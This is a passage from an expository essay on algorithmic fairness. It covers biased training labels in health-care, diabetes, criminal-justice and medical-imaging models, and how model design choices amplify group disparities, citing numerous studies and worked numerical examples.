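In most fields, nobody has a second label to check against. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also studied 25,918 felony arrest cases, where the label was rearrest and the target was actual offending. Because nobody records all offending, they simulated it. Adding the neighborhood of arrest improved the model under some assumptions about how neighborhood and offending were related but not under others. To apply the rule for dropping inputs, researchers therefore need either some measurement of the target or a defensible theory of how the label came about.

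### Diabetes: a diagnosis or a blood test

Diabetes offers a cleaner comparison, because a US health survey gave participants blood tests whether or not a doctor had suspected the disease. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used data from about 18,000 participants between 2011 and 2018. They built one label from doctors' diagnoses alone and another that counted a person as diabetic if either a doctor had diagnosed the disease or the blood test indicated it.

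A person who rarely sees a doctor can have diabetes for years without a diagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses underestimated risk for every group compared with the combined label, and the error was worse for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for White ones. Giving the model each person's race and ethnicity, along with age and body mass index, did not correct the error.

With the combined label, including race and ethnicity corrected an underestimate of risk for Asian patients. A model without them gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, below the 1.5% at which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume screening is worthwhile. The observed rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. Under that model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening they could expect to benefit from.

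Which inputs a model should use therefore depends on the quality of the label. Leaving out race harmed Asian patients in the diabetes data even though the label was good, while leaving out past spending and demographics together helped Black patients in the care management data because the label was bad.

### Why data and design are hard to separate

In the care management case, the model that best fits cost uses all 150 inputs. The smaller model fits cost less well but finds more of the sick Black patients. Relative to the best fit, its introduced disparity is negative, meaning that the designer reduced the disparity by fitting the records less closely.

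Suppose the designer starts with the smaller model and adds past spending. The disparity grows while the records and label stay the same, so by definition the increase comes from design. But adding past spending would not have caused this increase if the hospital had spent the same amount on equally sick patients. The increase depends on both the unequal spending and the decision to use past spending as an input, so it makes little sense to attribute it to either one alone.

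Choosing cost as the label raises a problem similar to the employer's choice of lateness in the hiring example. The disparity counts as inherited, but the manufacturer's later repair showed that it could have trained from the start on the diagnoses listed in the same insurance claims.

There were ordinary reasons for choosing cost. Insurers record it carefully, and saving money was one of the program's aims. Predicting cost was also common in the industry. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But the programs do not reduce every kind of spending. They mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a manager who cared only about money would therefore have had reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label.

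### Newer evidence on cost-based scores

The most detailed recent audit is *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* by Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026). They repeated the label swap on the synthetic care management data, training one regression model to predict cost and another to predict the number of chronic conditions from the same inputs. They then converted both sets of predictions into numbers of conditions so that they could compare the errors directly.

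The version trained on cost underestimated Black patients' number of conditions by about 0.60 more than White patients', compared with 0.13 for the version trained on conditions. Changing the label therefore narrowed the gap by 0.47 conditions (interval 0.35 to 0.58), or nearly four-fifths.

Modenesi and colleagues then grouped patients with similar medical histories and checked the commercial score's errors within each group. In a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions on average. This group included about 49% of Black patients' records, compared with 33% of White patients'. So part of the racial gap arose because the score underestimated illness in very sick people in general, and a larger share of Black patients were very sick.

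Within the same set, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Raising everyone's score in the set by the same amount would help many Black patients but leave this second gap unchanged.

The audit also found a disparity between women and men, which a check on race alone would have missed. Compared with its errors for men, the cost-trained model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73. The model trained on conditions showed no such gap, and the gap in the commercial score was much smaller, at 0.11. These results describe synthetic records, so they may not match the original patients exactly.

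This kind of label check may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the care management data and identified the less biased label from a sample of 1,024, about 3% of the available data.

Predicting cost more accurately can move disadvantaged groups further down a ranking. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, pays private health plans more for members it expects to cost more. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* found that a machine learning model called Franklin was much more accurate than the current formula for every racial and ethnic group reported.

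| Share of group in the lowest tenth of predicted cost | Current formula | Franklin |
|---|---|---|
| Black beneficiaries | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| Hispanic beneficiaries | 12.2% | 22.9% |
| White beneficiaries | 9.6% | 8.8% |

Franklin's figures for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries were close to the actual shares, 16.0% and 23.1%. That is an improvement for forecasting a plan's bills. But if a health system used the same predictions to decide who needed extra care, the more accurate model would probably rank more Black and Hispanic patients as low priority.

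Even for payment, past spending may be the wrong standard, because a plan that is paid less for a group has less to spend on that group's care. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* tested formulas that move payments for minority groups towards a chosen "fair spending" target without changing total spending. The trade publication Managed Healthcare Executive reported in *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) that such changes could reduce disparities without disrupting the payment system. Someone still has to decide what level of spending is fair, because it can't be determined from spending records.

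### Replacement labels have faults too

One objection to the label-swap test is that the new label is also a stand-in. A chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so a patient who seldom sees a doctor may look healthy on the new label as well as on cost. A simple count also treats mild and severe conditions alike. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that labels of every type can be biased, including instrument readings. It asks dataset publishers to state who chose each label and how it was produced, and to flag stand-ins such as cost.

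The program itself can also distort the label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of bias in labels and points out that enrolling in a treatment program can raise a patient's costs while improving her health. A model trained on her later costs would treat the cost of successful treatment as a sign of greater need. A model trained on flare-ups could rate her as no longer needing the help that is keeping her well. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect of this kind on their health measures.

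Counts of diagnosed conditions can also contain errors, but they can still reveal bias in the original label if their error differs less between the groups. If doctors missed 10% of conditions in both Black and White patients, the count would be too low for everyone but would still compare the groups reasonably well. If they missed more among Black patients, the count would understate those patients' needs, and the real health gap at equal risk scores would be larger than Obermeyer's team reported. Blood pressure and blood sugar give some protection against this because they don't depend on a doctor having diagnosed a disease, although uneven testing can distort them too.

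The objection is stronger when someone wants to know the correct answer. The swap test gave shares of Black patients of 14.1%, 21.0% and 26.7%, but it cannot show which share a fair program would have. It can also miss a fault that two labels have in common. If patients from one group seldom see a doctor, their spending and their number of diagnoses may both be too low, and switching from one label to the other could leave the disparity almost unchanged. Modenesi and colleagues argue that audits in general have this limit, because comparing a model with a recorded outcome cannot reveal bias in that outcome.

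Need may also have been the wrong target. The sickest patients don't always gain the most from care management, though health systems assume they do. A comatose patient on a ventilator has very high needs but can gain little from a nurse's phone call. Someone who has just started insulin may be much less ill and benefit a great deal.

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tested this with 9,266 adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance program mainly for people with low incomes. All were in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics kept contacting the highest-risk patients first. The other switched to a model that estimated how much the program would reduce each patient's visits, and contacted those with the largest estimated reduction first. The switch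 reduced visits by 92.4 per 1,000 patients per month compared with the clinics that kept the old ranking, and the effect was similar across racial and ethnic groups.

The clinics and Waymark, the company delivering the service, decided together which clinics would switch, rather than assigning them at random, and savings from fewer visits pay for Waymark's work. The result is still a good reason to doubt that ranking by need and ranking by benefit select the same people. Sheth and colleagues also needed a label for benefit. They trained their model on emergency visits and hospital stays, so a patient who felt much better but went to hospital just as often would count as not helped.

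## Testing the records: arrests, missing outcomes and uneven measurement

The label in the care management software, cost, was recorded accurately but measured the wrong thing. Institutions often have the opposite problem, where the label names the right thing, such as a new offense or an infection, but staff record it more completely for one group than for another. Changing the label helps little, because the institution usually has no better one. Improving the model doesn't help either, so the resulting disparity counts as inherited.

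### Unequal detection

Recidivism tools are meant to predict new offenses, but their makers usually train them on new arrests. Suppose a town has two groups of 1,000 people on probation. Over two years, police arrest 160 people from group A and 80 from group B. More people in group A may have reoffended, police may have caught a larger share of those who did, or both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
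| History 1: people who reoffend | 320 | 320 |
| … share whom police arrest | 50% | 25% |
| History 2: people who reoffend | 320 | 160 |
| … share whom police arrest | 50% | 50% |
| Arrests on file in either history | 160 | 80 |

A model trained on this file will rate group A as twice as risky as group B, which is wrong in the first history and right in the second. If police arrested the same individuals in both, the two files are identical, and so is every statistic an auditor could compute from them, including calibration and false positive rates. The auditor therefore needs information from outside the institution's own records to detect this fault.

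For drug crime, outside evidence supports the first history. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug crimes.

### Four risk tools and the crimes missing from the file

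Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, used national surveys to estimate what arrest records leave out. They examined four risk scores already in use: the Public Safety Assessment's scores for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest, a pretrial tool from Virginia, and the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale. The formulas are public and do not use race. They could not include COMPAS because its formula is secret. They calculated all four scores for 10,000 people drawn at random from Harris County, Texas, court records from 1992 to 2012.

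The researchers first compared the scores of Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offense, and found small differences. They then added estimates of the offenses that had not led to arrest. For drug crimes and driving under the influence, they took arrest rates from a survey that asks people about their own conduct. For property, violent and sexual crimes, they used a survey of victims. Arrest rates for drug crimes and driving under the influence were higher for Black men than for White men.

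Let A be a group's arrests for one type of offense and AR the share of such offenses that lead to arrest. The estimated number of unrecorded offenses U is then:

U = λ × A/AR − A

λ is the share of the group's offenses committed by people who are already in the arrest file. If police made 100 drug arrests in a group and the arrest rate was 5%, the group committed about 2,000 drug offenses. With λ at 1, that leaves 1,900 unrecorded offenses. An arrest rate of 10% would leave 900. Zilka and colleagues randomly assigned these offenses within each group, giving higher odds to people with earlier arrests for the same type of crime. The resulting histories were part real and part synthetic. They then matched people again, this time on all their crimes.

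| How much higher Black people scored, as a share of the score's range | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8% | 10.7% |

Each person's score is the same in both columns, but the columns compare different groups of people. Suppose police record half of one man's crimes and a quarter of another's. If each has two arrests, the first has committed four crimes and the second eight, yet matching them on arrests treats them as equals. If each has committed eight crimes, the first has four arrests and the second two, so a tool that counts arrests rates the first man as riskier.

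On the Public Safety Assessment's scale of 1 to 6, the average gap for any new arrest grew from about 0.06 of a point to 0.36. The gap would matter most for people close to a threshold.

The size of the increase depends on assumptions that nobody can check with these data. The figures in the table were calculated with λ set at 1, which means that people with an arrest record committed every crime in their group. That can't be literally true, but the gap between Black and White people persisted when Zilka and colleagues lowered λ as far as 0.3 and when they changed the odds in the lottery. Estimating λ from data made the gaps slightly smaller. National arrest rates may also be wrong for Harris County. When the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the gap in the score for any new arrest doubled to 14.2%.

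Their results for Hispanic people were much less stable, partly because the victim survey included too few of them to give reliable arrest rates. Because the researchers matched people on past crimes, the study shows a bias in how the tools treat criminal histories but doesn't directly measure how badly the scores predict future offending.

### Do arrests for violence track offending?

One common response is to train and test these tools only on arrests for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, set out the evidence for this approach. The racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix among people arrested. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to the police found lower arrest rates for Black offenders than for White ones. Police also have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than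 for minor ones.

The four-instrument study gives this argument some support, since the gap in the Public Safety Assessment was smaller for violent arrests than for arrests of any kind. Zilka and colleagues think drug and driving offenses probably explain the difference.

To test the argument, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues analyzed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White.

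| Share of incidents leading to arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Arrest rates were higher for White offenders in every category, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so the statewide arrest rates differed by 20 points.

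A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending for people in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are Black. A designer who assumed that police always over-arrest Black people and lowered their risk scores to compensate could make this error worse.

It is harder to say whether race affects arrest within a given place. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues also ran regressions that adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, and found that the direction of the race effect depended on which incidents they included. They suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with little trust in the police may cooperate less. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

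The case for using violent arrests is strongest for murder, where most known incidents lead to an arrest and the racial gap is fairly small. But murders made up only about 0.3% of the incidents, too few to serve as the label for a general tool. The racial gap was also small for rape, but only about a quarter of known rapes led to an arrest, so a tool trained on violent arrests could rate sex offenders as less dangerous than they are. These rates also leave out crimes that police never heard about, and in the 2019 victim survey, people reported only about two in five violent victimizations to the police.

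Some designers use convictions instead of arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes a model trained this way so that wrongful arrests would not count as reoffending. A conviction is better evidence that a person committed a crime, but somebody still has to detect the crime first.

### When the outcome never happens

Courts never see what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the records have outcomes only for people who were released. These selective labels can mislead a model. Suppose two groups are equally likely to miss court, but judges are stricter with group B.

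| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss court if released | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Released by judges | 800 | 500 |
| … of whom miss court | 200 (25%) | 75 (15%) |
| Apparent risk if jailed defendants count as appearing | 20% | 7.5% |
| Apparent risk if jailed defendants count as missing court | 40% | 57.5% |

A model trained on released defendants will rate group B as safer, because the judges released only its safest members. Counting the jailed defendants as appearing makes group B look safer still. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that people in jail practically always appear in court, so this mistake is easy to make. Counting them all as people who would have missed court makes group B look like the riskier group. The last two rows also give the lowest and highest possible true risk for each group,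 and the range is much wider for group B because judges jailed more of its members.

Money can also affect whose outcomes are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that after a judge sets bail, the defendant may or may not pay it. Two people given the same bail by the same judge can therefore have different records because only one could afford to pay and be released.

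In the example, biased judges produce a model that favors the group they treated harshly. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that this reversal can occur, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the outcome is measured accurately. If police also arrest released members of group B more readily for the same conduct, those arrests raise the model's estimate for group B again, and the model could end up favoring either group.

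Standard statistical corrections reweight released defendants so that they resemble everyone who came before the court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these methods often fail, even when the data include everything the judges saw. If judges never release a certain type of defendant, there is nobody of that type to reweight. The paper proposes filling in missing outcomes with the experts' own decisions where experts consistently agree. This works if the experts are right, but any prejudice they all share will be included in the labels.

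The method based on lenient judges provides a better check where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. In their study of a New York bail algorithm, Arnold and colleagues also measured how much the missing outcomes mattered. They estimated the algorithm's racial gap at about 8 percentage points. Using only released defendants lowered that estimate by 1.2 points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

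Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later found that selective labels also harmed accuracy more than fairness. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, a working-paper version of their 2025 article, they report that correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial disparity. One input behind that disparity was an earlier felony conviction, which was more common among Black defendants than among White defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

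New York judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so missing outcomes could be a bigger problem in a court that jails far more people. Data from lenient judges also can't correct for unequal policing, because the New York measure of misconduct includes new arrests.

### Patients nobody tested

In medicine, missing outcomes are often recorded as healthy ones. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with an infection. Doctors test 90 of the infected patients in group A and 60 in group B, and the hospital records everyone without a positive test as uninfected. Even if the tests are perfect, the records show infection rates of 9% in group A and 6% in group B.

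Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use definitions based on laboratory results. Under such a definition, an untested patient automatically counts as negative. A missing outcome is at least visible as a gap in a court file, whereas an untested patient can look exactly like a healthy one.

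Undertesting means that patients in one group get fewer tests than equally risky patients in another. Chang and colleagues asked when this would make a model worse at ranking one group's patients by risk. They found that the answer depends on how the groups differ:

- If the groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same link between symptoms and disease, undertesting creates no gap in ranking. The model can't tell the groups apart, so the missed cases affect its scores for both equally.
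- If one group is sicker on average, undertesting that group opens a gap. Undertesting the healthier group does much less harm. In simulations, it left a difference of at most 0.01 in the probability that the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one from the same group.
- If the same symptoms mean different things in the two groups, a gap can open unless doctors' testing decisions follow the true order of risk within each group. Heart attacks, for example, can look different in women and men, so doctors who test for the typical male symptoms may miss women at high risk.

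These results assume that a patient's recorded features fully determine whether she is ill, which is rarely true in a hospital. They also apply only to ranking. A model can rank patients correctly and still score them all too low, so that too few pass a fixed threshold for treatment. Doctors who trust those scores may then test the neglected group even less.

Chang and colleagues looked for unequal testing across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. A researcher who treats "no test" as "no disease" in this database would therefore make that assumption more often for Black patients. The comparison did not hold the patients' risk constant, so it doesn't prove that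 Black patients were undertested.

### Checking routine labels against expert ones

Sometimes an auditor can have experts remeasure the same cases. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) examines software that outlines breast tumors on MRI scans. Such software tends to do worse for younger women, and the usual explanation is that their denser breast tissue hides the edges of a tumor. But the outlines used as labels could also be worse for younger women, which would distort both training and evaluation.

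The dataset had two outlines for each of 1,506 patients, one by an expert radiologist and one by an existing automatic program. The program produced a high-quality outline for patients aged 40 or under about 70% as often as for those aged 55 or over, so its outlines were clearly biased. Many medical datasets rely on automatic or partly automatic outlines.

Parikh and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of younger, middle-aged and older patients. They scored each model by how well its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

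| Labels used for training | Labels used for checking | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Expert, with hard cases balanced across ages | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Automatic | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model. Checking it against the automatic outlines instead of the expert ones made the gap look 40% larger, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler" effect. Biased labels can exaggerate a disparity, as they did here, or conceal it, as in Harris County, where matching on arrests hid most of the disparity.

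For the third row, the researchers tested whether younger patients simply had more hard cases. They gave each age group 143 easy cases and 206 hard ones, but the gap hardly changed. They conclude that the younger women's cases were qualitatively harder. Tumors in younger women were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, so a hard case in a younger woman may have little in common with a hard case in an older one.

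For the last row, Parikh and colleagues trained the same model design on the automatic labels. The gap was 66% larger than in the first row. Only the labels had changed, so they account for the extra 0.026. The researchers describe this as amplification, but they compared models trained on two sets of labels, not a model's outputs with its own training labels.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They replaced some expert outlines with automatic ones, judged that the gap had not meaningfully changed, and rejected the idea that label quality drove the disparity. But they used only automatic outlines that closely matched the experts' and that reviewers had rated as good, so there was little bias to introduce. In one version, the gap in average overlap even rose to 0.057. Replacing all the labels, as in the last row of the table, is a much stronger test.

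A gap of 0.040 remained when experts supplied all the labels. Some of it could still reflect label bias, because dense tissue makes outlining harder for radiologists too.

### Bounds when nobody can measure again

Nobody can count the crimes that police missed, but an auditor can ask how many there would have to be to change her conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that there were no wrongful arrests, that arrest records captured all reoffending by Black defendants, and that some White defendants had reoffended without being caught.

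At ProPublica's rates, police arrested 390 of every 1,000 White defendants again, and 187 of those 390 had low scores. Of the 610 with no new arrest, 140 had high scores. If 120 of the 610 had in fact reoffended, the White reoffending rate would be 51%, the same as the Black rate. The records don't show which scores those 120 people had, but we can bound the error rates by assuming first that all of them had low scores, then that all had high scores.

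| | White: all 120 had high scores | White: all 120 had low scores | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20/490 = 4% | 140/490 = 29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 187/510 = 37% | 307/510 = 60% | 28% |

Even if both groups had reoffended at the same rate, the false positive rate would have been higher for Black defendants and the false negative rate higher for White defendants. Under these assumptions, hidden crime by White defendants therefore couldn't explain the error-rate gaps in the COMPAS dispute. The gaps would have been larger than ProPublica reported for most ways of distributing the 120 people across scores.

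The evidence that COMPAS was calibrated is more fragile. The scores passed a statistical test of calibration against new arrests, but Fogliato and colleagues found that they would fail if as few as 20 White defendants had reoffended without being arrested. This worst case assumes that all 20 had a score of 8, where the recorded difference between the groups was already largest. When the researchers limited how many could share a score, the number needed rose only to 30.

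Bounds like these can be too wide to be useful. In the same data, the probability that COMPAS ranks a random White reoffender above a random White non-reoffender was about 0.69 based on arrest records. If there were enough hidden reoffenders to equalize the groups, that probability could have been anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Surveys of victims and offenders can narrow the range by showing how much crime police plausibly miss and among whom.

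Bounds can also help an institution avoid a harmful correction. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that it overestimated the risk of new arrest for White offenders relative to Black offenders. Correcting this would mean lowering White offenders' scores or raising Black offenders'. But if police had missed just 6.9% of White reoffenders and no Black ones, the original score could have been calibrated for actual offending, and the correction would have introduced a bias against Black offenders.

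## Testing what the model adds to the same records

An auditor needs outside evidence to find crimes that police never recorded or infections that doctors never tested for. To find out what a model adds, she mostly needs the institution's own records and permission to retrain the model. The experiment has four steps:

1. Fix the records, the label and a set of test cases that no model trains on.
2. Change one design choice, such as the model's size, its inputs or the length of training.
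3. Train each version many times with different random seeds, which are the numbers that set the computer's random choices.
4. Compare the disparity in each version's output with the disparity in the labels of the test cases, and with the output of the other versions.

If the disparity differs between versions by more than chance would produce, the design choice caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

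### Why one training run is not enough

A neural network, the type of model behind most modern AI, starts training with random internal weights and processes the records in a random order. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this randomness. They trained the same small network 50 times to predict income from US census survey data, and compared its error rates for women and men. The gap between those error rates varied widely from run to run, while overall performance varied much less.

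The variation was as large as before when the researchers changed only the order of the records, but most of it disappeared when they changed only the starting weights. The network's predictions were least stable for underrepresented groups and depended strongly on the last records it had processed.

An auditor who trains each of two designs only once could therefore mistake luck for an effect of the design. A vendor could also exploit this variation. Ganesh and colleagues showed that choosing the order of the records for a single pass was enough to control the gap, with little effect on overall performance, so one low-disparity model is weak evidence about the process that produced it. Because the gap also changes between passes within one run, they suggest tracking it across those passes when dozens of full runs would take too much compute.

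### Measuring amplification

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of software that scores the work of students learning English, defines bias amplification as a subtraction. Let Δ be the difference between two groups in the share of people with the favorable result:

BiasAmp = Δ(model) − Δ(labels)

The study also breaks this quantity down into classification errors. In a group of n people, a model selects everyone whose label is favorable, minus the people it misses (false negatives, FN), plus the people it selects wrongly (false positives, FP). Its selection rate therefore differs from the label rate by (FP − FN)/n, and for groups A and B:

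BiasAmp = (FP_A − FN_A)/n_A − (FP_B − FN_B)/n_B

Suppose a bank tests two models on 100 past borrowers from each group. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, according to the records | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 1 approves | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| … wrong approvals | 10 | 5 | |
| … wrong refusals | 5 | 20 | |
| Model 2 approves | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| … wrong approvals | 10 | 10 | |
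| … wrong refusals | 10 | 10 | |

Model 1 amplifies the gap by 20 points because its mistakes favor group A and hurt group B. *BRIDGE the Gap* predicts this pattern when one group is scarce in the training data and training minimizes the average error, since mistakes about a small group add little to the average. Model 2 does not amplify the gap, even though it is wrong about 40 people, because its mistakes cancel out within each group.

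### A controlled study with artificial groups

Researchers can't set the original disparity in real records by hand, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took standard collections of small images and randomly labeled half of the object types "positive" and the other half "negative". They inverted some of the images, like photographic negatives, to form one group and used the normal images as the other. They then trained networks to tell positive from negative object types.

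The researchers controlled the bias with a number ε between 0 and 0.5, inverting positive images at a rate of 0.5 − ε and negative images at 0.5 + ε. With ε at 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positives and 80% of the negatives, so a network that ignored the object and only checked for inversion would be right about 80% of the time.

Their measure allows for any number of groups and labels:

BiasAmp = average over groups a and labels t of ± [P(model predicts t | a) − P(label is t | a)]

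The sign is plus when label t is more common in group a than overall, and minus otherwise. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, the score is half the change in the gap, so Model 1 would score 10 points instead of 20. Hall and colleagues averaged most results over 20 random assignments of object types.

| What they varied | What happened to amplification |
|---|---|
| Bias in the records | Zero when group and label were unrelated, then mostly rising until the bias was nearly total |
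| Model capacity, including depths of 8 to 110 layers | High for models with too little capacity, lower in the middle, higher again at the top |
| Amount of training data, 10% to 100% | Low with very little data, then higher, then falling as data increased |
| Length of training | Strongest early on, then declining, with a slight rise near the end |

Hall and colleagues think that small networks amplify because they can pick up only the easiest signal, which here was inversion. Large networks can pick up both signals and use the group to become more confident. Very small training sets reduce amplification, but only because the network does not learn the biased pattern well enough to exaggerate it.

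Accuracy was an unreliable guide to amplification. Deeper and wider networks were always more accurate on the test images, even in the range where amplification was rising. The researchers also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Accuracy was highest at a setting of 0.00019 and amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so tuning only for accuracy may leave some avoidable amplification. Overconfidence, where a model is right less often than its predicted probabilities imply, was also an unreliable warning sign, because it rose with amplification among high-capacity networks but amplification fell as overconfidence rose among low-capacity ones.

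The study's best evidence about causes comes from two further experiments. In the first, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network predicted inversion and the object determined the group. Early in training, the networks then reduced the bias instead of amplifying it. In the second, they blended two photographs into one, with one showing the group and the other showing the class to predict. They then varied how visible each photograph was. When the group was hard to see, the networks reduced the bias. Once the group photograph was more visible than the other, amplification increased steadily.

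A model that reads job applications can often recognize an applicant's sex from a first name, but the applicant's ability is much harder to judge. If the image results carry over, we should expect such a model to amplify bias. They may not carry over fully, because the groups in those experiments were artificial and every task had only two classes. To check how easily a model can recognize group membership, a developer may also have to build a model that predicts people's sex or race, which many developers want to avoid.

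### Weak features and small groups

Some amplification occurs even with the best possible model. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) measures it without comparing groups, as the share of cases a model assigns to a class minus the true share. Suppose three-quarters of cases are positive and the features barely separate positives from negatives. The most accurate rule then calls nearly everything positive. By the paper's formula, it would call about 99% of cases positive if the two classes' averages were half a standard deviation apart. Any correction would make the predictions less accurate.

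The same effect can occur between groups. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B repaid, and the model knows only which group each person belongs to, the most accurate yes-or-no rule approves all of group A and none of group B. The threshold alone turns a 20-point gap in repayment into a 100-point gap in approval. Because the best fit to the records also does this, the definitions used here count this amplification as inherited, and only amplification beyond it as introduced.

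Leino and colleagues also found a kind of bias that designers can remove. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its error. With too little data, gradient descent gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. If most of these weak features point towards the same class, their excess weights add up and the model predicts that class too often.

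To isolate the effect, the researchers generated data in which both classes were equally common, so the best possible model would have had no bias. They added weak features, up to hundreds of them, that all pointed to one class, and trained models on 100, 500 or 1,000 cases. The models predicted that class too often, and this bias grew as the researchers added weak features and shrank as they added data. In a network that classified celebrity photographs as "attractive" or "not attractive," removing the overweighted features eliminated 95% of the bias in its predictions. Across their experiments, this method did not reduce accuracy.

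In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) try to predict when a model will amplify bias. They train one model on both groups and measure the gap in its accuracy between them, then compare this with the gap between two models trained on one group each. If the first gap is larger, pooling the groups has amplified the bias. They derive formulas for both gaps in simple linear models and a simplified neural network. The gaps depend on the number of features and parameters per record, the noise in each group's labels, and the penalty on large weights.

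The theory predicts amplification even when the groups are the same size and no misleading clue links group to outcome. The risk is high when a model has more parameters than there are records and the number of features is about equal to or greater than the number of records. Training one model on both groups can also help. In a test with handwritten digits colored red or green, the researchers gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate models for each color did much worse on green, but a single model did about equally well on both because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red examples.

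This theory and the image study measure amplification differently, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Hall and colleagues counted how often a network predicted each label for each group, and found the strongest amplification early in training. Subramonian and colleagues compared errors with those of separate models, and predict almost no amplification after a short training time, but more later on for large models. A claim that a system amplifies bias therefore needs to include the formula used to measure amplification.

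*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how, when groups differ in size, standard training can arrive near a "stereotypical" model, which fits the majority and neglects features that matter only for the minority. The paper also derives a minimum amount of extra training needed to get past that model. A designer who stops training when the average error levels off may stop too soon for the smaller group.

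### Equal accuracy, unequal disparity

The bank's two models each misjudged 40 of 200 borrowers, so both were 80% accurate. One approved 30 more people from group A than from group B, and the other approved 10 more. An employer or lender who looks only at accuracy has no reason to choose one over the other.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) notes that models in the "Rashomon set", the collection of models that perform about equally well on the same task, often differ substantially in fairness. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that developers can often build many such models and choose the one with the smallest disparity. US discrimination law gives them a reason to do this, since a firm can be liable if it refuses an alternative that serves its business equally well and harms a protected group less.

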